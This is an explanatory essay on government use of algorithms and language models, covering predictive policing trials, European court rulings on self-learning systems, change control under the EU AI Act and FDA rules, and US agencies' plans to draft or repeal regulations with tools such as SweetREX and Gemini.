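Real-world tests are scarce. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the earthquake method in which the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not measure how long-term use would affect where patrols are sent.

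The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's maker sent to the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The software made about 80 predictions a day for a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day.

Such a test is usually impossible because evaluators don't know which places officers visited. They need this information because, as the company argued, a patrol deters crime by its presence, so a failed prediction may mean that the police prevented the crime. The Markup asked 38 police departments for these records, and only Plainfield supplied more than one day of them. Plainfield's officials also said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so deterrence is an unlikely explanation for the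 misses. But The Markup did not compare the predictions with randomly chosen places or an experienced officer's guesses, so the 0.5% success rate shows that most predictions were wrong, but not that the software was worse than the alternatives.

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology firm, hired its engineers, took over its customers and acquired some of its intellectual property, but said it had not bought any crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had already bought a competing product, HunchLab, in 2018. Workshop slides from the National Academies list PredPol as shut down in Los Angeles and SoundThinking's patrol tool, Resource Router, as still in use.

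Predictive policing has continued after the product ended. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page reports that in September 2026 the news site 404 Media found that the US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, still sees promise in prediction, provided police confirm that the tools work. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the British campaign group Liberty calls for independent testing before and during use, and a traceable record of how each system reached its decisions.

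### Whether good results can replace reasons

Liberty asks for both tests and explanations, but some scholars think good tests would often be enough. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) compares an algorithm with a thermometer. An agency that fines a food company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. In Coglianese's view, an agency could similarly justify a black-box model under American law by describing the type of algorithm, stating the objective, and showing that the results meet that objective at least as well as the existing process does.

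The comparison with the existing process is important to this argument. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese's report for a US government advisory body, describes the choice as "digital algorithms versus human algorithms". Officials get tired, give too much weight to recent events and hold racial prejudices, and it can be hard to find any reason behind a group's decision.

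In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make the related charge that people apply a double standard to AI. A loan officer may turn down an applicant because of an unshaven face and then sincerely give some other reason. Nobody demands a scan of the officer's brain, so Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to demand the inner workings of a neural network. They support a right to an explanation, but think it should resemble the short statement of reasons that a good official writes, because a longer and more technical account would help few people. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues believe the double standard persists because people wrongly think they understand how other humans decide.

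Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans are opaque but denies that this settles whether AI may be equally opaque. Human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, and people have long experience of what to expect from it. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may go wrong in unfamiliar ways, including new and better-hidden kinds of discrimination. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

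Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since two caseworkers can read the same file very differently. The point about stability is stronger, and it weakens the thermometer analogy, because a thermometer that passes a test will normally go on working the same way and a self-learning system may not. Someone has to keep testing such a system, and the tests have to be good enough to catch a change for the worse. (Passing them may not satisfy the law either, since courts can limit self-learning systems on other grounds.)

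### When outcome testing is enough

Eva and PredPol suggest three conditions under which results can do most of the work of an explanation.

| Condition | Eva | PredPol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Laboratory results within 24 to 48 hours | Daily incident reports, but victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes |
| Unbiased feedback | The laboratory result does not depend on what Eva predicted, and negatives count | Records depend partly on where the software sent officers |
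| An agreed goal | Find as many infected travellers as possible | Disputed |

Bias in the feedback is the most dangerous failure because it can make a bad system look good. In the urn model, once every patrol goes to B, every discovered crime is in B, as the system predicted. The patrols have changed the records that people use to judge the system, so an evaluator who used only those records would report perfect accuracy. Ensign and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a decision determines which outcomes become visible. A parole board, for instance, never learns whether someone it refused to release would have reoffended.

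A public body can often fix this by making some decisions at random or reserving some for learning. That is acceptable when the burden on each person is small. Travellers whom Eva picked had to isolate for a day or two while waiting for their results. Random welfare investigations, which Rotterdam carried out, are more intrusive. Few people would accept releasing prisoners at random to improve a model.

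Predictive policing never had a goal clear enough for a decisive test. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area to get patrols in proportion to its crime, The Markup counted correct predictions, and the company claimed to prevent crimes. Others question whether patrols are the right response at all. Accurate predictions of where crime happens do not settle whether to send patrols or do something else. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of crime data and land use found that many aggravated assaults took place on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the findings to decide where to build, and community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces.

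Even when all three conditions hold, good average results do not explain why the system chose a particular person. Eva's log could also show whether a traveller was chosen because recent travellers from the same region had tested positive unusually often, or because Greece had too few results from there to be sure. With a black-box model, an agency could show people that its choices were accurate overall, but they would have no way to find mistakes in their own cases.

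Eva's designers let the program decide alone only where everyone agreed on the goal, such as using border tests to find infections. Grey-listing a country cut travel from there by about 39%, so automating the grey list would have required officials to decide how many visitors they were willing to lose to prevent one infected arrival. They preferred not to set a number, and without one, no test could have shown whether an automatic grey list included the right countries. Eva therefore only suggested countries for the list, and the government's COVID-19 task force and the prime minister's office made the decisions.

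## Court rulings on systems that change their own criteria

A self-learning system can be unlawful even if it produces good results. Between 2018 and 2023, the constitutional courts of France and Germany and the EU's top court each limited what public bodies may do with systems that revise their own criteria. The courts were reviewing legislation rather than a particular self-learning system: a French law that had not yet taken effect, an EU directive on airline passengers, and two German police laws.

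### French officials must know their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let public bodies take more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, to strike it down. *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) sets out their argument that if an algorithm can revise the rules it applies, the administration cannot know which rules produced a decision. They added that the constitution gives the prime minister the power to make regulations, and that an agency that let a program write its own rules would be handing it this power. They also argued that France has to publish its regulations, which is impossible if nobody can determine the rules in advance.

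The court rejected the senators' challenge and upheld the law, but its narrow reading gave them most of what they wanted on self-learning systems. It read the law as only allowing an algorithm to apply rules and criteria that the responsible public body had defined beforehand, so the law had not transferred any power. That body must also keep control of the algorithm and how it develops, so that it can explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The court therefore held that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual if it can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

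The ruling also bars a public body from deciding by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. SAS's formula could therefore not have settled a teacher's case in France by itself. The duty to explain in detail probably also rules out some complex models, even ones with fixed criteria, like Rotterdam's fraud model.

The words "sole basis" leave a large gap, because the ruling seems not to cover a decision that an official signs, even if the official follows the algorithm every time. People who appeal get more protection, because the administration must then reconsider the decision without relying only on the algorithm, and a judge can demand to know the algorithm's characteristics.

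The French judges did not define "control and validation" either. A public body that approves each new version before using it clearly validates it, but it is unclear whether a single approval of the procedure that generates new versions also counts as validation.

### Airline passengers and "pre-determined criteria"

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details, such as itinerary, payment and baggage, to a national police unit one or two days before departure. The unit's computers compare the details with databases of wanted people. They can also check the details against "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out passengers whom nobody suspects yet. The European Commission gives the example of someone who buys a last-minute ticket in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use. An official reviews every hit before the unit passes it on.

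A Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the country's constitutional court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but read many limits into it. For example, it held that the word "pre-determined" rules out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

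The wording of the directive might have been reason enough, but the judges also said that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. An official would then have nothing to review, inspectors could not tell whether the flag was lawful, and the passenger could not show that it was discriminatory. Using such technology could therefore deprive people of an effective legal remedy.

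The human check matters here because most hits are wrong. François Biltgen, a judge at the CJEU, said that five out of six people whom the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. (His *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (2024) reviews five of the court's rulings.) Errors on this scale are hard to avoid when the people sought are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million passengers are involved in serious crime, and that a program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag almost 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. An official who has to find the 90 needs to know what each flag is based on.

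Pre-determined criteria can still change, but as in France, the important question is whether people make the changes. The CJEU requires the police units to review the criteria regularly and update them based on experience, partly to reduce false matches. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and they may not put a protected group at a disadvantage even if their wording is neutral.

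The judgment also says who may see the criteria:

- Passengers need not learn the criteria while the authorities are handling their case, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue.
- If they do sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the operation of the programs. So must the passenger, unless state security is at stake.
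- The data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator may investigate them.

The objection to unexplained output predates disputes over machine learning. Biltgen starts with a 2006 case in which Spain had refused visas and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. The CJEU held that Spain should have checked for itself whether the two were a serious threat. The case involved no machine learning, but Spanish officials had acted on an entry whose reasons they didn't know.

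### Whether the judgment also bars locked models

A police unit could train a model on past cases, lock it and argue that its criteria were now pre-determined. The court did not say whether this would be lawful, and legal scholars disagree about what its judgment implies.

The ruling can be read as a wide ban because the judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, and because their remarks about opacity apply equally to a black-box model that has stopped learning. But the words "without human intervention or review" would be pointless if the judges had meant to exclude every learned model.

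Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the ban as strictly covering only systems that can change their criteria without any human involvement, or that are too opaque for an effective legal remedy. The ban may have covered most AI software available at the time, but security agencies could get around it with software that gives satisfactory reasons, or with a method in which people intervene during the learning. Thönnes did not welcome this conclusion. He had worked for an organisation that was fighting the directive in court, and he thought the CJEU should have struck the directive down.

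Others are less certain. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage "rather ambiguous" and thinks it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Thönnes returned to the question with Niovi Vavoula in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). They consider the exact scope of the ban debatable and say the only clear point is that the judges insist on meaningful human intervention.

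The narrow reading fits the text better, since a locked model does not modify anything. But that reading would not help a police unit much if its model were a black box, because the unit would still have to let passengers understand how the program works and let a judge examine its criteria. Being readable may therefore matter as much for a learned model as being locked. A locked version of Amsterdam's Smart Check, with its 15 curves, might meet these requirements, while Rotterdam's 500 trees probably would not.

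*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) reports a lack of public information about how the police units' technical systems work. The Dutch government, for instance, has named the portal that stores and analyses passenger records, but has not said what part it plays in generating the criteria.

### Whether human profiling is any clearer

The CJEU suggested that officials could look for behaviour, as people prepare for a flight and travel, that experience has shown to be suspicious. Gerards objects that this shifts prediction to people, who also think in stereotypes, so one risk of discrimination would replace another. Gerards also finds it far from obvious that human profiling would make fewer mistakes or be more transparent.

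Gerards does not think that locking a model solves the problem either. A model locked after passing its checks becomes less relevant as new information about suspects and convictions comes in. One that keeps learning stays up to date, but officials can easily lose track of how it works. Gerards would have liked the CJEU to require safeguards against discrimination during training, and ways of detecting discriminatory output.

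Human review has its own weaknesses. In their Verfassungsblog article, Thönnes and Vavoula cite research in which people tended to follow a computer's advice when it agreed with their prejudices. They also doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can examine each one properly. The judges told governments to write clear and precise rules for this review, but gave them little guidance on what the rules should say.

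Gerards's objection is strong on bias and accuracy, since Amsterdam's caseworkers also turned out to be biased, but it is weaker on transparency. An inspector can read a written criterion about late cash bookings, count whom it affects and challenge it, whoever thought of it. An inspector cannot do this with an officer's hunch. Human profiling is therefore clearer only if officers write down their criteria before applying them, which the directive requires, as the CJEU reads it.

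### German police databases

The German case concerned software that links police records. In 2017, the state of Hesse bought Gotham from the American company Palantir and ran it as hessenDATA. It drew on case files that also cover witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents. About 2,100 people had access, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those, they were trying to prevent crimes before any specific danger had arisen. Hamburg had a law very similar to Hesse's but had not applied it yet.

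On 16 February 2023 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, struck down the preventive powers in both laws. Its judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), also discusses self-learning systems, which refine the profiles that police officers use or create new ones. As these systems learn, they can depart from their original programming until the state can no longer supervise them, a point on which the judges cited the CJEU. The judges concluded that police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards.

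For analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the judges went further and required the legislation itself to rule out self-learning systems explicitly. A police promise not to switch on such a function would not be enough. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation", mainly to signal that the software would not evaluate content on its own, but that falls well short of an explicit ban.

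This part of the judgment is guidance for future laws. The complainants also challenged the safeguards around AI, but did not show in enough detail how these might violate their rights, so the judges did not examine them.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht was clearer than the CJEU about systems that do not learn. It said that even rigidly programmed software can be too complex for either the police or the people affected to scrutinise. The court did not ban such software, but lawmakers must provide a protective legal framework if they want to allow intrusive forms of it.

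The judges also wanted the criteria to be fixed, documented and public. Parliament must set the basic limits on data and methods, but it may leave technical details to the authorities because these need frequent updating. The authorities must then set out their criteria in general terms, keep reliable records and publish the criteria. The judges wanted this because people rarely discover that police have analysed their data, so hardly anyone sues and courts get few chances to correct the rules. Data protection officers can also compare police practice with the published criteria. A system that changed its criteria every night could hardly comply, because the published version would be out of date within a day.

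| Court | Where the limit applies | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseil constitutionnel | Decisions about individuals by algorithm alone | Algorithms that revise their rules without the responsible body's control and validation | New versions that the body controls and validates |
| CJEU | Criteria for flagging airline passengers | Self-learning systems that change without human intervention or review | Criteria that officials update, and perhaps locked models |
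| Bundesverfassungsgericht | Police data analysis before there is an identifiable danger | All self-learning systems, by an explicit ban in the law | Self-learning systems in other police work, with special safeguards |

### Slow compliance

Nobody can appeal any of the three rulings, but governments still have to carry them out. Hamburg's provision was void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own under strict conditions until it passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

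The passenger-data ruling has had a slower effect. In 2022 Thönnes expected long legal battles in national courts and pointed to three German cases that a Wiesbaden court had already referred to the CJEU. Almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, issued *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The board found that some countries had begun to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It called for precise rules on what authorities must tell passengers and courts, but gave no guidance on whether police units may use locked models.

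### Approving changes in advance

All three courts accept that criteria may change as long as people control the changes, but they say little about what that control involves day to day. Engineers and regulators call this kind of control "change control", meaning rules on which changes to an approved system are allowed, who must approve them and how they are logged.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates changes to "high-risk" systems, which include those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, must assess it against the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue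 to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

So the Act allows self-learning systems in principle, but providers are expected to state beforehand how they may change. Article 15(4) also addresses the kind of runaway feedback that the PredPol simulations showed. Developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures, which the Act does not specify, against any feedback loops that remain.

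American regulators of medical devices faced the same problem with software that reads scans or heart rhythms. A company that makes a significant change to an approved device normally has to apply again, which discourages it from improving a model with new data. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. For instance, it might plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing a version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a reserved set of test images.

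The American arrangement is stricter in one important way, because the FDA reviews the plan. Under the AI Act, providers of benefit systems assess their own systems without outside review, so a city that builds its own model can set its own limits and decide that they are adequate. Medical software is also easier to test, since a biopsy can often show whether the software was right about a tumour, while Amsterdam's label "investigation-worthy" had no comparable test.

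Article 43(4) and the French ruling may also conflict. A model that retrained itself overnight, within limits described in advance, would not need a new assessment under the Act, but no official would have seen the new rules before they applied to somebody. It is uncertain whether French judges would accept the advance approval as "control and validation". An agency can avoid the question by having an official approve every version before it is used.

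### A benefits model retrained every month

The rent-grant formula shows what a change plan needs. The city approved this version in January, with a cut-off of 50%:

score = 1.0 − 0.002 × income + 0.4 × children + 0.003 × rent

The family in the rent example, with an income of €1,600, two children and a rent of €700, gets the grant. The city now wants to retrain the formula every month on recent decisions.

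An obvious safeguard would be to limit changes in each number to 10% a month. Suppose the weight on income grows by 10% every month while the other numbers stay the same.

| Version | Weight on income | Family's score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.00200 | 0.70 | 67% | Grant |
| February | −0.00220 | 0.38 | 59% | Grant |
| March | −0.00242 | 0.03 | 51% | Grant |
| April | −0.00266 | −0.36 | 41% | Refusal |

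Each step complied with the rule, but by April the family had lost its grant even though its circumstances had not changed. The plan should therefore require comparing every new version with the one the city approved in January, not with the previous month's.

Limiting how far each number can move is still not enough, because small changes can combine to change a result. If all four numbers move by 10% against the family at once, the score is 0.9 − 3.52 + 0.72 + 1.89 = −0.01, or just under 50%, and the city refuses the grant. The city therefore also needs a fixed set of, say, 1,000 reference applications, and a rule that no more than ten of them may get a different result from January's. It should check separately that errors have not become more common in any one group, because all ten changed results could fall on single parents.

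Retraining would also reinforce the formula's mistakes. The January formula grants money to families that the old hand-coded rule would have refused, such as the one on €3,000 a month. Once the formula makes the decisions, each of these mistaken grants enters the training records as a correct decision, and the next retraining teaches the model to approve such families.

To break this loop, the city could choose 100 of its 1,000 monthly applications at random, give them to caseworkers who do not see the score, and train only on those. But with a tenth of the records, the numbers will vary more from month to month by chance, and more versions will fail the tests.

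With these limits in the plan, the city could sort changes as follows.

| Change | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers stay within 10% of January's, six reference results differ and no group's errors rise | Goes live once an official signs | The plan covers it |
| All numbers stay within 10%, but 31 reference results differ | The old version stays in use | Too many people would get a different answer |
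| Staff correct typing errors in the records and retrain | Same tests as in any other month | The plan covers corrections |
| The program also starts to use months out of work | Fresh approval | A new criterion, which may disadvantage women on maternity leave |
| The cut-off drops from 50% to 45% | Fresh approval | Who gets public money is a policy choice |
| A random forest replaces the formula | Fresh approval | Officials could no longer read the rules |
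| The city uses the score to pick tenants for fraud checks | Fresh approval | The system has a new purpose |
| The council changes the income rules | Fresh approval | Past decisions reflect the old rules |

Some of these rules may be stricter than the AI Act requires. For example, lowering the cut-off might not count as a substantial modification if the system still met all the Act's requirements. But it would change who gets the grant, so somebody accountable should decide whether to do it.

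Change control works less well on a black-box model. If the city switched to a random forest, each retraining could replace all 15,000 questions while leaving most results the same, and there would be no weights to compare. The city would have to rely almost entirely on the reference applications to detect changes, and these cannot reveal a change that affects only a kind of family nobody thought to include. Such changes can happen, as Eva's designers found when one invented record disrupted a black-box model's estimates for unrelated countries.

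### What the log must hold

Suppose the city refuses a tenant on 14 June and she complains in November, after the city has used and replaced five newer versions of its formula. An auditor needs the formula used on 14 June and the facts the city had about her that day, including any it has since corrected. With those, anyone can quickly recompute her score.

Checking whether the June formula was a legitimate successor to January's takes more. For each version, the log should hold:

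- the four numbers and the cut-off
- the records used for training and for testing, and which were which
- the program's code and settings
- the results of every test
- the name of the official who approved the version, the reasons and the dates it was in use

The record of each decision should include the system's version, the applicant's facts, the score, the result and any change an official made. The applicant's facts are easy to overlook, as Amsterdam found when it reran its analysis of Smart Check.

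The log should also include the versions that failed. If staff can retrain as often as they like, an unsound version may eventually pass by luck, and an auditor who saw only that version would not suspect it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing this way, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95^20).

It is hard to decide how long to keep all this, because the training records are about other people. The AI Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a tenant who is slow to complain. In the airline system, according to the European Data Protection Board, the police units must delete most passengers' data after six months but may keep records of their own processing for five years. An inspector in the third year could confirm that a unit had processed someone's booking, but could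 not rerun the criteria on everyone else who flew that day. The rent formula is easier to check. Repeating the training would require other tenants' records, but recomputing one tenant's score takes only her own facts and the four numbers, which the city could publish.

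## US agencies using language models to write and repeal regulations

In 2025 and 2026, American officials planned to use language models on a large scale, first to repeal regulations and then to write them. A city can log each version of its rent formula as four numbers and a cut-off, but a regulation consists of legal text and a long published explanation, with no underlying formula. If a language model drafts both the text and the explanation, an auditor has to work out where each provision came from.

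### SweetREX and the plan to delete half of all rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led early in President Trump's second term, wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained DOGE's presentation of the plan. DOGE's AI tool had marked 100,000 of more than 200,000 rules for deletion, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, and agencies had until 1 September to use the tool to finish their own lists of rules to delete.

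DOGE said in the presentation that two agencies had already tried the tool. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), it had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it had written "100% of deregulations". TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* repeats the HUD figure and reports that the tool got the law wrong.

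James Goodwin and Arvind Salem identify this tool as SweetREX in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. It is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year undergraduate. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. According to Skerry's *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, SweetREX was still in development in August 2025, so the July figures may describe an earlier version. The finished program was supposed to pick the rules to repeal, draft the proposals, analyse public comments and draft the final rules, with as much human oversight as each agency wanted.

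HUD's papers on SweetREX became public after Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, requested them. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the program would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions called elimination "the default case", and reviewers had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed, even though HUD would later have to justify the deletion in court.

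DOGE's plan left reviewers little time to disagree with the AI. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal. DOGE also estimated that SweetREX would get through more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for legal and policy staff. Even 36 hours would give people only 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that in practice the work often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to issue quickly.

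The program also had to identify provisions that went beyond what Congress had legislated, which DOGE wanted to remove. DOGE cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The same former official said that the ruling is vague about how Congress can delegate authority to agencies, and doubted that a language model could make reasoned judgements about it.

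Supporters mostly argued that time was short. In the Post's story, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), former DOGE chief attorney James Burnham called AI "one logical strategy" for making progress within a single presidential term. A spokesperson told the Post that AI was meant to add to staff's judgement, not to replace it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes a more modest case, in which AI searches the federal rulebook for duplication and conflicts with statutes, and staff do the remaining work. The free-market group still expects that a court might strike down a final rule over a small error.

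It is unclear how much of this happened. The figures for HUD and the consumer bureau come from DOGE, which was promoting the tool. HUD has not said whether it deployed SweetREX and does not list it in its inventory of AI uses. A person familiar with the HUD papers told FedScoop that neither the papers nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would show whether any HUD rule resulted from SweetREX.

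### The Transportation Department's plan to draft with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of rule-writing with Gemini. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest, ProPublica reported the following month. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. The goal was to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, whereas complex rules can take months or years. The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

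Zerzan said that the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. This has some merit, since an outdated rule stays in force until its replacement is finished. The presenter's reasoning was weaker, because he dismissed most of a rule's preamble as "word salad" when the preamble is where an agency sets out the reasons that a court will review. The demonstration produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text.

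Several employees told ProPublica that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One expected to end up proofreading AI drafts. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" do the rulemaking. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people were left to catch errors.

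The plan may have been partly for show. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for federal AI, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to write rules this way elsewhere. One called it "very much a marketing thing".

### What the public had learned by December 2026

The wave of repeals that DOGE predicted for the autumn of 2025 had not arrived when Ascher and Lewis wrote about it. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Agencies have been more open about using AI on public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, and the Transportation Department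 uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

Agencies do not say which rules AI helped to write, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, so people who want to sue over it don't know which rule to challenge. Bridget Dooling, a law professor and former White House regulatory official, considers this the main obstacle to a lawsuit. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises the argument.

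Campaigners have started by suing for information. Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies for records on the use of AI to dismantle regulations. Student Defense, which represents students, sued the Education Department to find out whether it had used AI to review and answer comments. Neither lawsuit asks a court to strike down a rule.

Litigation over cancelled National Endowment for the Humanities grants revealed how DOGE staff had used ChatGPT, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The staff had asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter, a civil-rights lawyer quoted in the article, warns that an agency could just as easily tell a model to discard every comment that mentions race.

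### What American law asks of a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency making a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and publish a final rule with its reasons. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* notes that revoking a rule requires the same steps and an explanation for the change. Drafting is only part of this process, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

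Courts set aside agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained what this means in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expert judgement.

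An agency must defend a rule on the grounds it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot substitute better ones after someone sues. It must also address significant public comments. Staff may summarise the comments for the person who decides, but a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" summaries may break the law.

Agencies have long used computer models to forecast things like pollution. They must also explain each model's assumptions and method, and fully defend any part that someone challenges. Ascher and Lewis, who both work for the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that this duty extends to language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. Ascher and Lewis think an official who merely approves the output after 12 minutes has not deliberated at all.

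Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel expect courts to be less demanding. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, they argue that judges will look at the published rule. If the agency has weighed the evidence, answered the main objections and explained its reasoning coherently there, judges will probably not ask how it used AI, unless something else makes them suspicious. Jones and Ünel point out that rulemaking was never as deliberative as the Act suggests. Agencies settle most of a rule before inviting comments and often hire contractors to read them, while industry groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit.

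Jones and Ünel are probably right about what judges will do, since judges already avoid questioning officials about their private reasoning. But a court that looks only at the finished text treats it as evidence that somebody thought about the problem, and language models weaken that evidence by making respectable reasons very easy to produce. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects agencies whose incentives stay the same to use AI to make their justifications look better rather than to improve their decisions. A contributor to Notice & Comment makes a similar point by imagining that HUD used AI at every step of repealing a housing rule. The public might find the process unusually responsive, because HUD could send more people individual replies.

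### Defending a model that somebody else trained

An agency that uses Gemini did not train it and can't explain how it arrives at a sentence. Whether that matters legally depends on what the agency uses the model for.

If the model drafts an explanation, the agency can check the draft. A lawyer can look up every case it cites and compare each figure with its source without seeing the model's training data. The published reasons then rest on evidence that anyone can examine. For the same reason, Jones and Ünel think an agency is safer asking the model for three possible standards, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and choosing one itself than adopting the only one offered.

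A rule is much harder for an agency to defend if the model supplies the evidence for it. Suppose Gemini estimates that a rule will prevent 40 deaths a year. It may have used no consistent method, in which case the agency could not describe or defend one. Officials would have to do a proper calculation and cite that instead. Coglianese suggests that good results can justify a black-box model, but that argument would be hard to use here because nobody has a set of correct regulations to test the model against.

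Omissions are the hardest part of a model's work to check. Ascher argues in an essay on first principles that an agency should not use a model's output if verifying it would take as much effort as doing the work itself. A lawyer can confirm that a rule is consistent with one precedent, but would have to repeat the search to confirm that it is consistent with all the relevant ones.

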